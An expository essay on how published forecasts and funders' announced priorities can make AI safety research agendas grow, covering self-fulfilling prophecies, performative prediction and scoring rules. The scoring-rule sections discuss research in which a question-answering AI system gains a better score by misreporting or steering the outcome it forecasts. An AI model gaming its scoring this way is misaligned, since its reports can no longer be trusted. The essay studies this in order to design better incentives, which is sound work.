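# Self-fulfilling forecasts and announced priorities in the growth of AI safety research agendas

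## How a forecast or announcement can make a research agenda grow

AI safety is research aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. The people who fund it, do it or write about it often say publicly which parts they expect or want to grow. Suppose a foundation announces that it will favour interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI model, and two years later researchers are publishing twice as many interpretability papers. The foundation may have caused the increase itself, by funding the work or persuading others to take it up, even though its announcement now looks like a good prediction.

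A research agenda, such as interpretability, is a line of research with a shared problem and shared methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a yearly survey by the research group Arb Research, sorts about 800 links into several dozen agendas. Some of its interpretability entries concern reverse engineering, or breaking a model into interacting parts and working out what each part computes. Control is the study of how supervisors could get useful work out of a model while preventing sabotage, on the assumption that the model is actively working against them. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* describes scalable oversight as keeping a model to its intended goals when people cannot practically check its outputs directly.

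An agenda grows when its papers, researchers or funding increase over a stated period. Its size is separate from its promise, meaning how much it would contribute to making AI safe if people pursued it, so a large agenda may have little promise.

How a statement affects a research agenda depends on who makes it. A forecaster who publishes a 70% chance that control papers will double by 2028 has no budget, and can affect the number of papers only through readers who believe the forecast. A funder who announces a priority usually has money to spend on it, though not enough to decide what the whole field does. An AI lab, a company that trains advanced models, employs researchers directly and decides who else may study its systems. Arb Research estimates that the staff who train models to behave better fill more than 500 full-time posts "in some sense", and most labs have teams doing this work.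 A lab that announces more of it can make that happen by reassigning its own staff, so its announcement is closer to a plan than a prediction.

Some statements are harder to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists priorities ranging from testing AI systems to assessing the risk of losing control of them. The list provides no funding itself, but funders can adopt it and applicants can cite it. The Arb Research survey is a lesser example. Its compilers set out only to describe the field, but they hope to help new researchers learn their options, so a favorable comment about an agenda may draw people to it.

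### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the general mechanism in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). The paper begins from a sentence by another sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Merton called this the Thomas theorem. People act on what they believe about a situation, and their actions have effects whether or not the belief is correct.

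His example is an invented bank, the Last National Bank, which in 1932 is healthy and holds much of its money in a form it can pay out quickly. A false rumour spreads that the bank cannot meet its debts. Depositors who believe it withdraw their savings, the lengthening queue alarms other depositors, and after two days the bank really is insolvent. A bank does not keep enough cash to repay everyone at once, so enough people acting on a false rumour can make it true.

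Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, and this behaviour "makes the originally false conception come true". The prophecy has to be false at the start. If the bank in his story had already been failing, the rumour would have been accurate. This initial falsity also leads to what Merton called a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the beginning. A funder who names an agenda and then watches it grow can make this mistake in good faith.

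The falsity condition is harder to apply to research, though. The bank's solvency was a fact on Wednesday morning. Whether interpretability was "going to grow" on the morning of the foundation's announcement is much less clear, because the answer depended partly on what the foundation was about to do. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, met the same difficulty in other cases. When police attack an unruly crowd and it fights back, for example, it is hard to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand. Biggs instead asks what would have happened under a different belief. On his account, a self-fulfilling belief is either false or arbitrary, and it is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality.

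In his example, a teacher expects a student to do well. If that expectation leads to better teaching, and the better teaching leads to the good results, then the student would have had mediocre results if the teacher had expected them. If the student is simply able, the results are the same whatever the teacher believes. For a research agenda, the equivalent test is whether a different agenda would have grown instead if the funder had named that one.

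Merton's article contains a real example of this kind of test. White trade unionists of the time kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion itself led to the strikebreaking, because it left many Black workers with few jobs except those offered by employers whose workers were on strike. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers. Other things may have changed in those industries too, but the example compares what happened with and without the exclusion. A chart of an agenda's growth after an announcement includes no comparable case without the announcement.

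Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what caused what. British drivers keep to the left because they expect other drivers to, and the expectation sustains itself, but he does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy because nobody is confused about the cause. By this standard, a funder who announces a priority, pays for it and gets it has only carried out a plan. The misunderstanding arises when onlookers, such as a student choosing a thesis topic or a second funder, see the growth and conclude that the first funder had spotted something promising.

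The term "performative forecast" covers all of these cases. It means a forecast whose publication changes the chance of the outcome, whether or not anyone is confused and whether or not the forecast was false at the start. Some are still accurate after everyone has reacted to them, and theorists call these fixed points.

A forecast can also prevent itself from coming true by changing how people behave. Merton mentions this in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called a self-defeating prophecy. In an example from Econlib, an online economics library, twentieth-century warnings that population growth would bring mass starvation helped to spur research that improved farming and made such starvation unlikely. The AI safety equivalent would be a warning that an agenda is about to shrink for lack of people, which then attracts enough people to sustain it.

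### From statement to growth

Grants are the most direct way a statement can make a research agenda grow, and they have an effect before any money arrives. Researchers who read a funder's priorities use them to decide which proposal to write. A group that writes one on AI control will probably have read the literature, tried a small experiment and found collaborators, and it keeps some of this even if the proposal is rejected. The agenda can grow without the funder spending more in total. If the budget is fixed, the favoured agenda grows while others shrink, and its papers may double without the field growing.

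Jobs and mentoring places affect an agenda's growth more slowly. When a lab announces a new team, people who hope to join it start learning the relevant skills, including many whom the lab will never hire. Mentoring programmes pair newcomers with an experienced researcher for some months, and the newcomers choose from the projects the mentors offer. If most mentors offer interpretability projects this year, many of the newcomers will know interpretability best when they take on students of their own. An announcement can therefore keep an agenda growing for years.

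Announcing a research priority can also make the topic seem legitimate. A doctoral student who wants to study how AI systems might escape human control has to persuade a supervisor, and later reviewers, that this is a proper topic. This is easier now that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. The section helps even if a reviewer disagrees with the list, as long as the reviewer no longer thinks the topic is eccentric.

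Coordination differs from the other channels because it can work even when nobody is mistaken. Much of the value of joining an agenda depends on who else joins. Researchers working on the same agenda share software, test sets and a vocabulary, and they have colleagues who will read and extend their papers. A researcher who is otherwise indifferent between two agendas therefore has good reason to pick the one that others are about to pick, and a prominent forecast lets everyone identify it at the same time. As in Biggs's example of driving on the left, people are right to believe the forecast, and it comes true because they believe it.

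The last channel is relabelling, which means describing existing work in an agenda's terms, so that the agenda gains papers without any additional work. Agendas overlap enough to make this easy. Arb Research has separate entries for evaluations of deception, of scheming (strategic deception in pursuit of a hidden long-term goal) and of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), and concedes that its interpretability section "isn't very conceptually clean". A paper on models that hide their abilities could go under sandbagging or deception, and perhaps under control if its introduction were slightly rewritten. If a funder has just named one of these as a priority, the paper's authors have a reason to choose that label. They may do so sincerely, since the funder's announcement may have made them notice the connection.

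An agenda can also appear to grow by absorbing older ones. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 history of the field's research directions, reports that a direction rarely ends outright. More often, a newer one absorbs it or it becomes less prominent. Work that continues after a direction is absorbed presumably counts toward the newer one. The way events are collected can also create apparent growth. The history's yearly chart rises steeply from 2015, but the history notes that the height reflects how densely the compiler collected events, not how much work researchers did.

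Timing can help distinguish these channels. Authors can rewrite an abstract in an afternoon, but a grant takes months to award and longer to yield papers, and a new researcher takes years to train. A jump in papers within weeks of an announcement is therefore more likely to come from relabelling or work already under way than from people the announcement attracted.

### How promises turn into requirements

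The channels reinforce one another, and the sociology of expectations, a branch of science and technology studies, has an account of how. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements, an idea he later developed with Arie Rip. A promise here means a public claim about what a technology will do, not an agenda's promise as defined above.

Suppose researchers claim that interpretability will let a lab check a model for hidden deception before release. At first, nobody has to act on the claim. Then a funder finds it plausible and issues a call for deception detectors, and the researchers who win the grants have to deliver them. A second lab sees that a rival has an interpretability team and has to explain why it has none. Universities notice the vacancies and start a course. Several parties now have obligations, and each one that meets its own gives the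 others more reason to believe the original claim, even if nobody has built a detector that works.

Van Lente traced the conversion at several connected levels, up to western culture's general faith in technology, which he illustrated with the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Case studies like this help show how the links connect, but they don't estimate how much growth a given promise causes.

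There is some reason to expect the effect to be strong in AI safety. Brown and Michael (2003) argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most when a technology has not yet proved its practical value but still needs investment. Many safety agendas are in that position by design, because they aim at AI systems more capable than today's. Researchers can test a method on current models, but those tests can't fully show whether it will work on later ones, so people fall back on what others seem to expect.

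Biggs's description of an investment bubble fits this situation better than the bank run does. In a bubble, early investors believe that a scheme pays high returns, later investors put in money because they see the early ones profit, and this later money pays the early returns. Citations can work in a similar way. The first papers in an agenda get citations from people who joined later, partly because those papers were doing well. But a Ponzi scheme, Biggs's pure case, has no productive asset behind it and must collapse, whereas an agenda that grew on expectation alone may still produce something useful once several hundred people are working on it.

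### When a statement keeps people away

A forecast that an agenda will grow can also discourage people from joining it. Someone choosing an agenda may reason that if everyone is about to move into interpretability, jobs will be hard to get, a larger group will publish the obvious experiments first, and one more researcher will make little difference. The last concern probably matters more in AI safety than in most sciences, since many people enter the field to make a difference and deliberately look for neglected work. The Arb Research survey lists an agenda for finding good but overlooked ideas.

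Direct evidence for this channel is thin. *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, a guide for newcomers on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the two main paths, technical alignment research and governance, as increasingly competitive, and suggests that the bottlenecks probably lie elsewhere. This is one writer's impression of two very broad paths, not of any single agenda, and it does not establish that anyone changed course. Still, the channel is plausible alongside coordination. News of growth makes an agenda of ten people more attractive, since an eleventh is welcome, but it mainly signals competition in an agenda of a thousand, where the tools and the audience already exist. The same forecast might therefore speed up the growth of a small agenda and slow that of a large one.

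Announcements can also fail by being too vague. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, a study of nanotechnology, found that diffuse, open-ended promises are influential in policy debate but may hinder their own fulfilment. In large-area electronics and drug delivery, companies hesitated to invest in concrete products because nobody had specified the eventual demand, and each waited for the others to move. Academic researchers do not need customers the way manufacturers do, so the finding may apply only partly to AI safety. Still, it suggests that a call for "trustworthy AI" would prompt fewer people to act than a call for a tool that detects sandbagging in a named class of models.

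### Four explanations of a forecast that came true

If papers rose from 100 to 200 a year in the example of the foundation that favoured interpretability, at least four explanations would fit. They differ in what would have happened if the foundation had said nothing.

| Explanation | How the statement and the growth are related | Papers a year, had there been no statement |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | The foundation read the signs correctly, and its statement had no effect | 200 |
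| Causation | The statement brought in all the additional work | 100 |
| Both | Growth was coming, and the statement added to it | Somewhere between, say 160 |
| Common cause | A new result prompted both the statement and the growth | 200 |

The figures in the last column are invented. Nobody can observe the outcome they describe, because the foundation did make its announcement and papers reached 200.

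Emergent misalignment shows how a common cause could produce both an announced priority and the research that follows it. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. In its survey, Arb Research describes the topic as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of exciting work, and lists 17 outputs. A funder who read the original finding and declared the topic a priority within two weeks would have looked prescient by the end of the year, even though many other researchers who had read the same finding would have followed it up without any encouragement.

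Foresight and common cause have the same number in the table, and the distinction between them is not sharp. Any forecaster who is right without influencing the outcome must be relying on some sign correlated with it. The two cases differ in how public that sign was. A forecaster who predicted growth before the striking result appeared knew something others did not, while one who predicted it afterwards may only have repeated what any reader of the result could work out. The date of a forecast therefore matters nearly as much as its content, and a forecast made a month after a famous paper deserves much less credit than the same forecast made a month before.

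Biggs describes how economic historians have handled the equivalent problem with real bank failures. They test whether a bank's earlier finances, together with outside economic shocks, were enough to predict that it would fail. A self-fulfilling panic becomes plausible when these factors were not enough; otherwise, the historians don't need one to explain the failure. One can test agendas the same way, by asking whether earlier papers, hires and results already pointed to the growth that followed an announcement. The method infers a self-fulfilling effect from growth that the measured causes don't explain, so an analyst who failed to measure an important result could mistake its effect for a self-fulfilling one.

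## Theory: forecasts that change the outcome they are scored on

A forecaster whose words attract researchers to an agenda changes the growth they are trying to predict. The economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that this problem makes public economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his argument in *Performative Prediction*, any forecast with authority and reach causes economic activity that changes the outcome the forecaster was trying to predict. If he was right, nobody could accurately forecast the growth of an agenda that readers of the forecast might join.

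### When a published forecast can be right

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, were more hopeful. They separated private predictions, which don't affect the outcome, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which can draw voters to the likely winner or to the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome does not jump suddenly as the forecast changes.

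Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that the number of papers published each year on an agenda will double within two years. The true probability once people have reacted to the forecast is φ(p), where φ is called the response function. A fixed point is a forecast for which φ(p) = p.

The response function can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the true chance from 0 to 1 up the side. Accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve runs from the left edge to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no chance is below 0, and ends on or below it, because no chance is above 1. A curve without jumps must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point.

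In an invented example, a published forecast p that an agenda will double makes the true chance of doubling φ(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0 leaves that chance at 40%, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 90%. Solving p = 0.4 + 0.5p gives a single fixed point, 0.8. A forecaster can reach it without aiming for it, by repeatedly publishing the latest true chance. Publishing 0.4 makes the true chance 0.6, publishing 0.6 makes it 0.7, and publishing 0.7 makes it 0.75, so each revision halves the remaining distance to 0.8. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general result for machine learning, which is that a model that engineers keep retraining on data its own predictions have affected will converge, provided the data respond weakly enough to the model.

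Other response functions have more than one fixed point. Suppose a funder backs the agenda only if the published forecast is at least 50%, and the agenda has a 90% chance of doubling with the money and a 10% chance without it. The response function then jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at p = 0.5. Both values are fixed points, so if one forecaster believed 0.1 and another believed 0.9, whichever of them published would be accurate. This is what Biggs meant by an arbitrary belief. The forecaster's track record can't reveal that the belief was arbitrary, because it contains only the published forecast.

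There can also be several fixed points when the chance of the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, without a step. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) give an example in which a newspaper's AI system forecasts a bank run, with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable. If the newspaper starts slightly above it and keeps revising its forecast to match the true chance, the forecast rises towards 90%, and if it starts slightly below, the forecast falls towards 10%.

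Finally, suppose the step is reversed because the funder looks for neglected work and backs the agenda only if the forecast is below 50%. Any forecast below 50% then produces a 90% chance of doubling, and any forecast of 50% or more produces a 10% chance, so no forecast is accurate. The 1954 argument does not apply because the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it.

Thresholds like this are common. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances are below a fixed cut-off. A research field with one dominant funder might behave similarly. But if many funders use different thresholds, the jump smooths out and a fixed point returns. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the reversed step becomes φ(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, and a forecast of 0.5 is accurate.

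Smooth responses don't guarantee that a correct forecast exists for every kind of forecast. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended the question to a general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

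Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around the missing fixed point by randomising. For the reversed step, the forecaster tosses a coin and publishes either 0.5 or a number just below it. The true chance is then 10% half the time and 90% the other half, so it averages 50%, like the forecast. This makes the forecaster calibrated, at least for a reader who doesn't distinguish 0.499 from 0.5, because events given a 50% chance happen half the time. Perdomo proves that such a randomised forecast always exists, however abruptly the outcome responds. He also gives a way to find one from experience without knowing the response function. Its error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a few dozen agendas would give only rough calibration.

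But such a forecast can be worthless. The coin-tossing forecaster is off by 40 percentage points every time. In Perdomo's own example, the event's probability is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. The calibrated forecaster hovers around 0.5 and has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst available. A forecaster who published 0 or 1 would have an expected squared error of 0.01, because the forecast would then be right 99% of the time.

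### Why exaggeration can beat accuracy

That comparison uses the Brier score, a common way to grade probability forecasts. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an agenda an 80% chance of doubling gets a score of 0.04 if it doubles and 0.64 if it does not.

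If the true chance is q, the expected loss from reporting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures inaccuracy, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is, which is greatest when q is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. A forecaster usually can't change q, so they minimize their expected loss by reporting p = q, which makes the first term zero. Theorists therefore call the Brier score a proper scoring rule, and a strictly proper one because every other report has a higher expected loss.

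A performative forecaster can change both parts of the expected loss. If φ(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p replaces q, the expected loss is 0.4 − 0.3p, which falls as the forecast p rises.

| Published forecast | True chance after people react | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
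| 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The forecaster who reports 0.8 is exactly right but loses 0.16, while one who declares that growth is certain loses only 0.10. The second forecaster's inaccuracy adds 0.01 to the loss, but the announcement makes the agenda's growth easier to predict, which reduces the loss by 0.07. Anyone comparing long track records on such agendas would therefore rank the forecaster who exaggerates higher.

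Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning from steering. A forecaster can score well by learning what the world is like or by steering it towards outcomes that are easier to forecast.

A forecaster with influence can also gain by understating a weak agenda's chances, as well as by promoting a strong one. If the response function were φ(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the only accurate forecast would be 0.2, with an expected loss of 0.16 again. A forecast of 0 would lower the probability to 0.1 and have an expected loss of only 0.10.

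How much this matters depends on how strongly people respond. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, analyses a model in which the true chance moves a fraction α of the way from its original value towards the forecast. With an original chance of 80%, α = 0.5 gives the response function in the table. For weaker influence, Chan's formula gives a best report of 0.806 at α = 0.02, so an ordinary forecaster with few readers has almost no reason to exaggerate. The best report rises to 0.90 at α = 0.2 and is 1 once α exceeds about 0.29. The problem therefore mainly affects large funders, leading labs and very prominent forecasters, and only those who know their influence and care about their score.

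The direction of the distortion depends on how people react to the forecast. In a second model, Chan assumes that extreme forecasts pull the true chance back towards 50%, as when supporters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. The best report is then less extreme than the true chance. A reader would therefore need to know whether confident forecasts attract researchers to an agenda or put them off before correcting a funder's forecast for exaggeration.

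Honest forecasts do well when the funder has a 50% threshold. The response function is flat around 0.1 and around 0.9, so a small exaggeration makes the forecast less accurate without changing the agenda's chance of success. Honest forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected loss of 0.09. But if the agenda's chance without money were 30% instead of 10%, an accurate forecast of 0.3 would have an expected loss of 0.21, while one of 0.9 would still have a loss of 0.09. The forecaster would then have a reason to prefer the forecast that brings in the money, and could give it without saying anything false.

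Some forecasts may be meant to change an outcome rather than to score well. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), an overview of the machine-learning research, gives the example of predicting a disease in order to prevent it. A funder who announces a priority may likewise care more about the agenda's growth than about the forecast's Brier score.

### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different scoring rule could remove the temptation. They studied AI systems that only answer questions, but the same mathematics applies to a human expert. The expert knows how each possible report would affect the outcome, the person paying them does not, and the expert picks the report with the best expected score.

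They show that for every strictly proper scoring rule, some response functions have a single fixed point but give a better score to another report. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the report that scores best is almost never a fixed point.

For the Brier score with two outcomes, they also show that the gap between the report with the best expected score and the true chance is at most the steepness of the response function times the report's distance from 50%. If each percentage point in the forecast moves the true chance by a fifth of a point, the gap is at most 10 points. In the example with a slope of 0.5, the bound is 25 points, but the actual gap is only 10 because no report can exceed 100%.

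When there are two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, scoring rules can do much better. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules under which the best report is as close as one likes to the true probability it produces. If the response function's slope is also below one, there is only one fixed point, and the best report can be made as close as one likes to that point too.

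The drawback is that the exponential rules they construct make the stakes extremely uneven. As an illustration, they imagine paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A funder could hardly pay forecasters this way, and a forecaster whose true estimate was 50% would have little reason to work on the forecast.

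With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, even an impractical one, can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function with a given limit on influence. When influence is weak, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it. This result applies to the question "Will the agenda shrink, grow by less than double, or at least double?" but not to "Will it double?", which has only two outcomes.

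Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes, using the Brier score and 1,000 randomly generated linear response functions. Of these runs, 948 finished in time. The best report was 0.100 from the true probabilities on average, about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. It was further from the fixed point, by 0.152 on average, which is equivalent to moving about 11 points. Distances from the fixed point varied widely, though, and half of the reports were within 0.092 of it. These are toy models with a perfectly calculating expert, so the figures show that the errors need not be negligible but can't be used to estimate the errors of human forecasters.

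One remedy is to limit each forecaster's influence. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has little influence, the market price ends up near a fixed point, because no trader gains much by trying to move the outcome. But if the response function has several fixed points, the market may still settle on one for accidental reasons, such as where the price started.

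Chan proposes auditing the forecaster. An auditor might, for instance, obtain a foundation's internal documents and discover that its staff privately believed something other than what they reported. In Chan's model, the chance of discovery rises with the size of the misreport, and the forecaster pays a fine if caught. In the earlier example, the honest forecast is 0.8 and the unaudited forecaster says 1. If the chance of discovery is as high as the model allows, a fine of 1.5 times the worst possible Brier loss lowers the forecaster's best report to 0.9, and a fine of 15 times that loss lowers it to 0.81. No fine lowers it to 0.8. Chan proves that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, no fine makes the honest forecast the best report unless the true chance is 0, 0.5 or 1.

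Removing the reward for accuracy altogether does work in the model. A forecaster who gets a fixed fee whatever happens, and faces only the audit, does best by reporting honestly. But the auditor has to be able to recognise an honest forecast, and Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may sometimes look as plausible as the true probability. Chan adds that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. Auditing is probably a poor fit for forecasts of an agenda's growth, because a foundation may have no written estimate for an auditor to find.

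### Forecasting what happens if the funder commits

Another approach is to ask for forecasts conditional on a funder's decision. The response function φ(p) = 0.4 + 0.5p could arise if the agenda has a 90% chance of doubling when a funder commits to it and a 40% chance otherwise, and the funder commits with a probability equal to the published forecast, p. The overall chance of doubling is then 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which is 0.4 + 0.5p. The forecast changes this overall chance only by changing how likely the funder is to commit. Publishing a forecast doesn't change the 90% or the 40%, so a forecaster who reports those two numbers instead of the overall chance doesn't have to account for the forecast's own effect.

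In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) work out when this approach succeeds. They define a correct forecast as one that equals the distribution of outcomes that publishing it would produce, which is again a fixed point. A conditional forecast gives a separate forecast for each value of another variable, here the funder's decision. They compare conditional forecasts to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's forecasts of global temperature for different levels of emissions.

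Their main example is an epidemic. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. A forecast above 50% then leads to few infections and a lower one leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. But the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct, even though policymakers will read it and act on it.

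This works because the policy decision separates the forecast from the outcome. Once someone knows whether the policymakers imposed distancing, the forecast doesn't help them predict whether there will be many infections. In a causal diagram, where arrows show what can affect what, the decision separates the two if every route from the forecast to the outcome passes through it and nothing hidden affects both the decision and the outcome.

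Theorem 1 makes this condition exact. Suppose an analyst knows the causal diagram but not the strength of any effect in it. Boeken and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- The chosen variable separates the forecast from the outcome in the diagram.
- In every model that fits the diagram, the chance of the outcome given that variable is the same whatever the forecaster publishes.
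- In every such model, a correct conditional forecast exists.
- In every such model, a conditional forecast exists that is correct at least for the values of the variable that can actually occur.

The proof that the last statement implies the first uses a self-defeating prophecy. If even one route bypasses the chosen variable, one can construct a model in which the forecast's effect on the outcome along that route makes the forecast wrong. When separation fails, the diagram alone therefore can't guarantee a correct forecast, although one may still exist. The single forecast of 0.8, for example, was correct with no conditioning.

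Separation also makes learning easier. The forecaster who published a single number had to go through 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 to reach 0.8. A forecaster who estimates the two conditional chances from past agendas can get them right without these steps, given enough data and a record in which funders committed in some cases but not others.

### Why conditional forecasters may still misreport

A forecaster does not have a reason to report a correct conditional forecast just because one exists. Suppose the funder now commits with a probability equal to the forecast for growth if it commits. An honest forecaster gives growth a 90% chance with the commitment and a 40% chance without it. These forecasts have expected Brier losses of 0.09 and 0.24, so the honest forecaster's overall expected loss is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.105. If the forecaster says 100% instead of 90%, the funder always commits and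 the expected loss is 0.10. Exaggerating reduces the expected loss again, though by less than before, because the outcome is easier to predict when the funder commits.

Sometimes nobody can detect a misreport. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work that carries over directly to agendas. A funder will back either control or scalable oversight, whichever has the higher forecast chance of doubling if backed. The true chances are 50% for control and 25% for scalable oversight. An honest forecaster sends the money to control and has an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster who puts control at 20% but reports scalable oversight honestly sends the money to scalable oversight and has an expected loss of about 0.19. The lie lowers the forecaster's expected loss and halves the chance that the funded agenda doubles. Because control goes unfunded, nobody finds out whether it would have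 doubled with the money.

Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the decision can depend on the forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a constant payment, ensures that the best-scoring report is correct, even for the option the funder chooses. This holds even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. They offer two remedies, each with an additional requirement.

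One remedy is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision. If the funder always picks the option that looks best in the forecasts, the funder can pay the forecaster according to how well that option turns out. In the example, the forecaster would receive 1 if the backed agenda doubled and 0 otherwise. The forecaster would then earn 0.5 on average by steering the money to control and only 0.25 by steering it to scalable oversight, and so would want the funder to make the better choice.

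That payment alone doesn't stop the forecaster from saying 90% for control instead of 50%, since the funder makes the same decision either way. So Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy about the chosen option. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the options, which is 0.25 here, or the forecaster could again earn more by steering the funder towards the more predictable agenda. The funder therefore needs to know that the options differ in value by at least some minimum amount.

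A side effect of this remedy is that the forecaster earns more if the agenda grows. This does no harm as long as the forecaster influences the agenda only through the funder. But a forecaster who also gives talks and advises students could increase their payment by promoting the agenda.

The other remedy is to score only the inaccuracy, leaving out the part of the Brier loss that comes from unpredictability. In the table, the forecast of 0.8 would then have a loss of 0 and the forecast of 1 a loss of 0.01, so the honest forecast would score better. The funder doesn't know the true chance, but can estimate the inaccuracy from repeated outcomes. Suppose ten agendas that got the money each had a forecast of 90%, and seven of them doubled. The squared gap between 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.04. Subtracting 0.7 × 0.3 / 9, or about 0.023, to allow for luck leaves an estimated inaccuracy of about 0.017.

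Boeken and colleagues show that scoring with such an estimate makes honest forecasting the best strategy for the options that can occur, provided a correct forecast exists. The method needs only two outcomes for each option, the fewest from which the estimate can be calculated. But a single agenda provides only one outcome, since it either doubles over the two years or does not. The funder would have to pool agendas and assume that they all had the same chance of doubling, which is doubtful when one is evaluations, with hundreds of researchers, and another is a theoretical project with five.

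### Where conditioning on the funder fails

Conditioning on the funder's commitment works only if the forecast affects growth solely through the funder's decision. Suppose a respected forecaster says that an agenda will probably double if the funder commits, and the funder then declines. Students who read the forecast may already have started work on the agenda, and a second funder may have stepped in. The forecast might then have raised the chance of doubling without the commitment from 40% to 60%. The conditional forecast therefore has its own response function, because the chance of doubling depends on what was forecast even when the funder's decision is held fixed.

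Theorem 1 allows the forecaster to condition on more than one variable, so they could ask what happens if the funder commits, a lab opens a team and a mentoring programme adds places. But three yes-or-no variables give eight combinations, and there may be no past agendas for some of them. Other channels, such as an agenda coming to seem legitimate, are hard to define as a condition. Boeken and colleagues concede that the assumption of separation may be hard to justify in practice.

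A shorter horizon helps in some cases. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used a short horizon so that new policies would have little time to affect the outcome. Similarly, most of an agenda's papers over the next three months will come from work already under way, so a forecast is less likely to change them. But a three-month forecast is less useful to a funder choosing what to support for the next five years.

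Conditional forecasts can also mislead when the funder knows something that the forecaster does not. Suppose half of a set of agendas are strong and have an 80% chance of doubling, while the rest are weak and have a 20% chance. Funding does not change these chances. The funder can tell the agendas apart and backs only the strong ones. The correct forecast for an agenda is then 80% if the funder commits and 20% if it does not. Someone who read that difference as the effect of funding would overestimate the effect by 60 percentage points.

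In this case even the conditional forecast can become performative. If the funder responds to an optimistic forecast by lowering its standards and backing every agenda, the share of backed agendas that double falls from 80% to 50%, although the agendas themselves have not changed. The hidden difference between strong and weak agendas affects both the decision and the outcome, which violates the separation condition.

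The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar bias in markets that advise on decisions. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives an example in which market prices make it look as though a company should keep a chief executive it should dismiss. He constructed the example as a worst case, and found the problem rare across many other possible correlations. It may be more common among research funders, because a large part of their job is picking agendas that are likely to succeed.

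Hanson's remedy is for the decision maker to reveal what they know, or to let people with access to that information trade in the market. He would also tell traders clearly when a decision is about to be made. A research funder could publish its internal ratings of agendas before asking for forecasts, but that announcement might itself draw people to the highly rated agendas.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

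A remaining problem is that nobody can score the forecast for the option the funder rejected. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, addresses this by randomising the decision. The funder still favours the option with the better forecast, but gives every option some chance of being chosen. It then divides the forecaster's score by the probability it gave to the option chosen, a method called inverse-probability weighting. Unlikely choices count for more when they happen, which makes up for their rarity.

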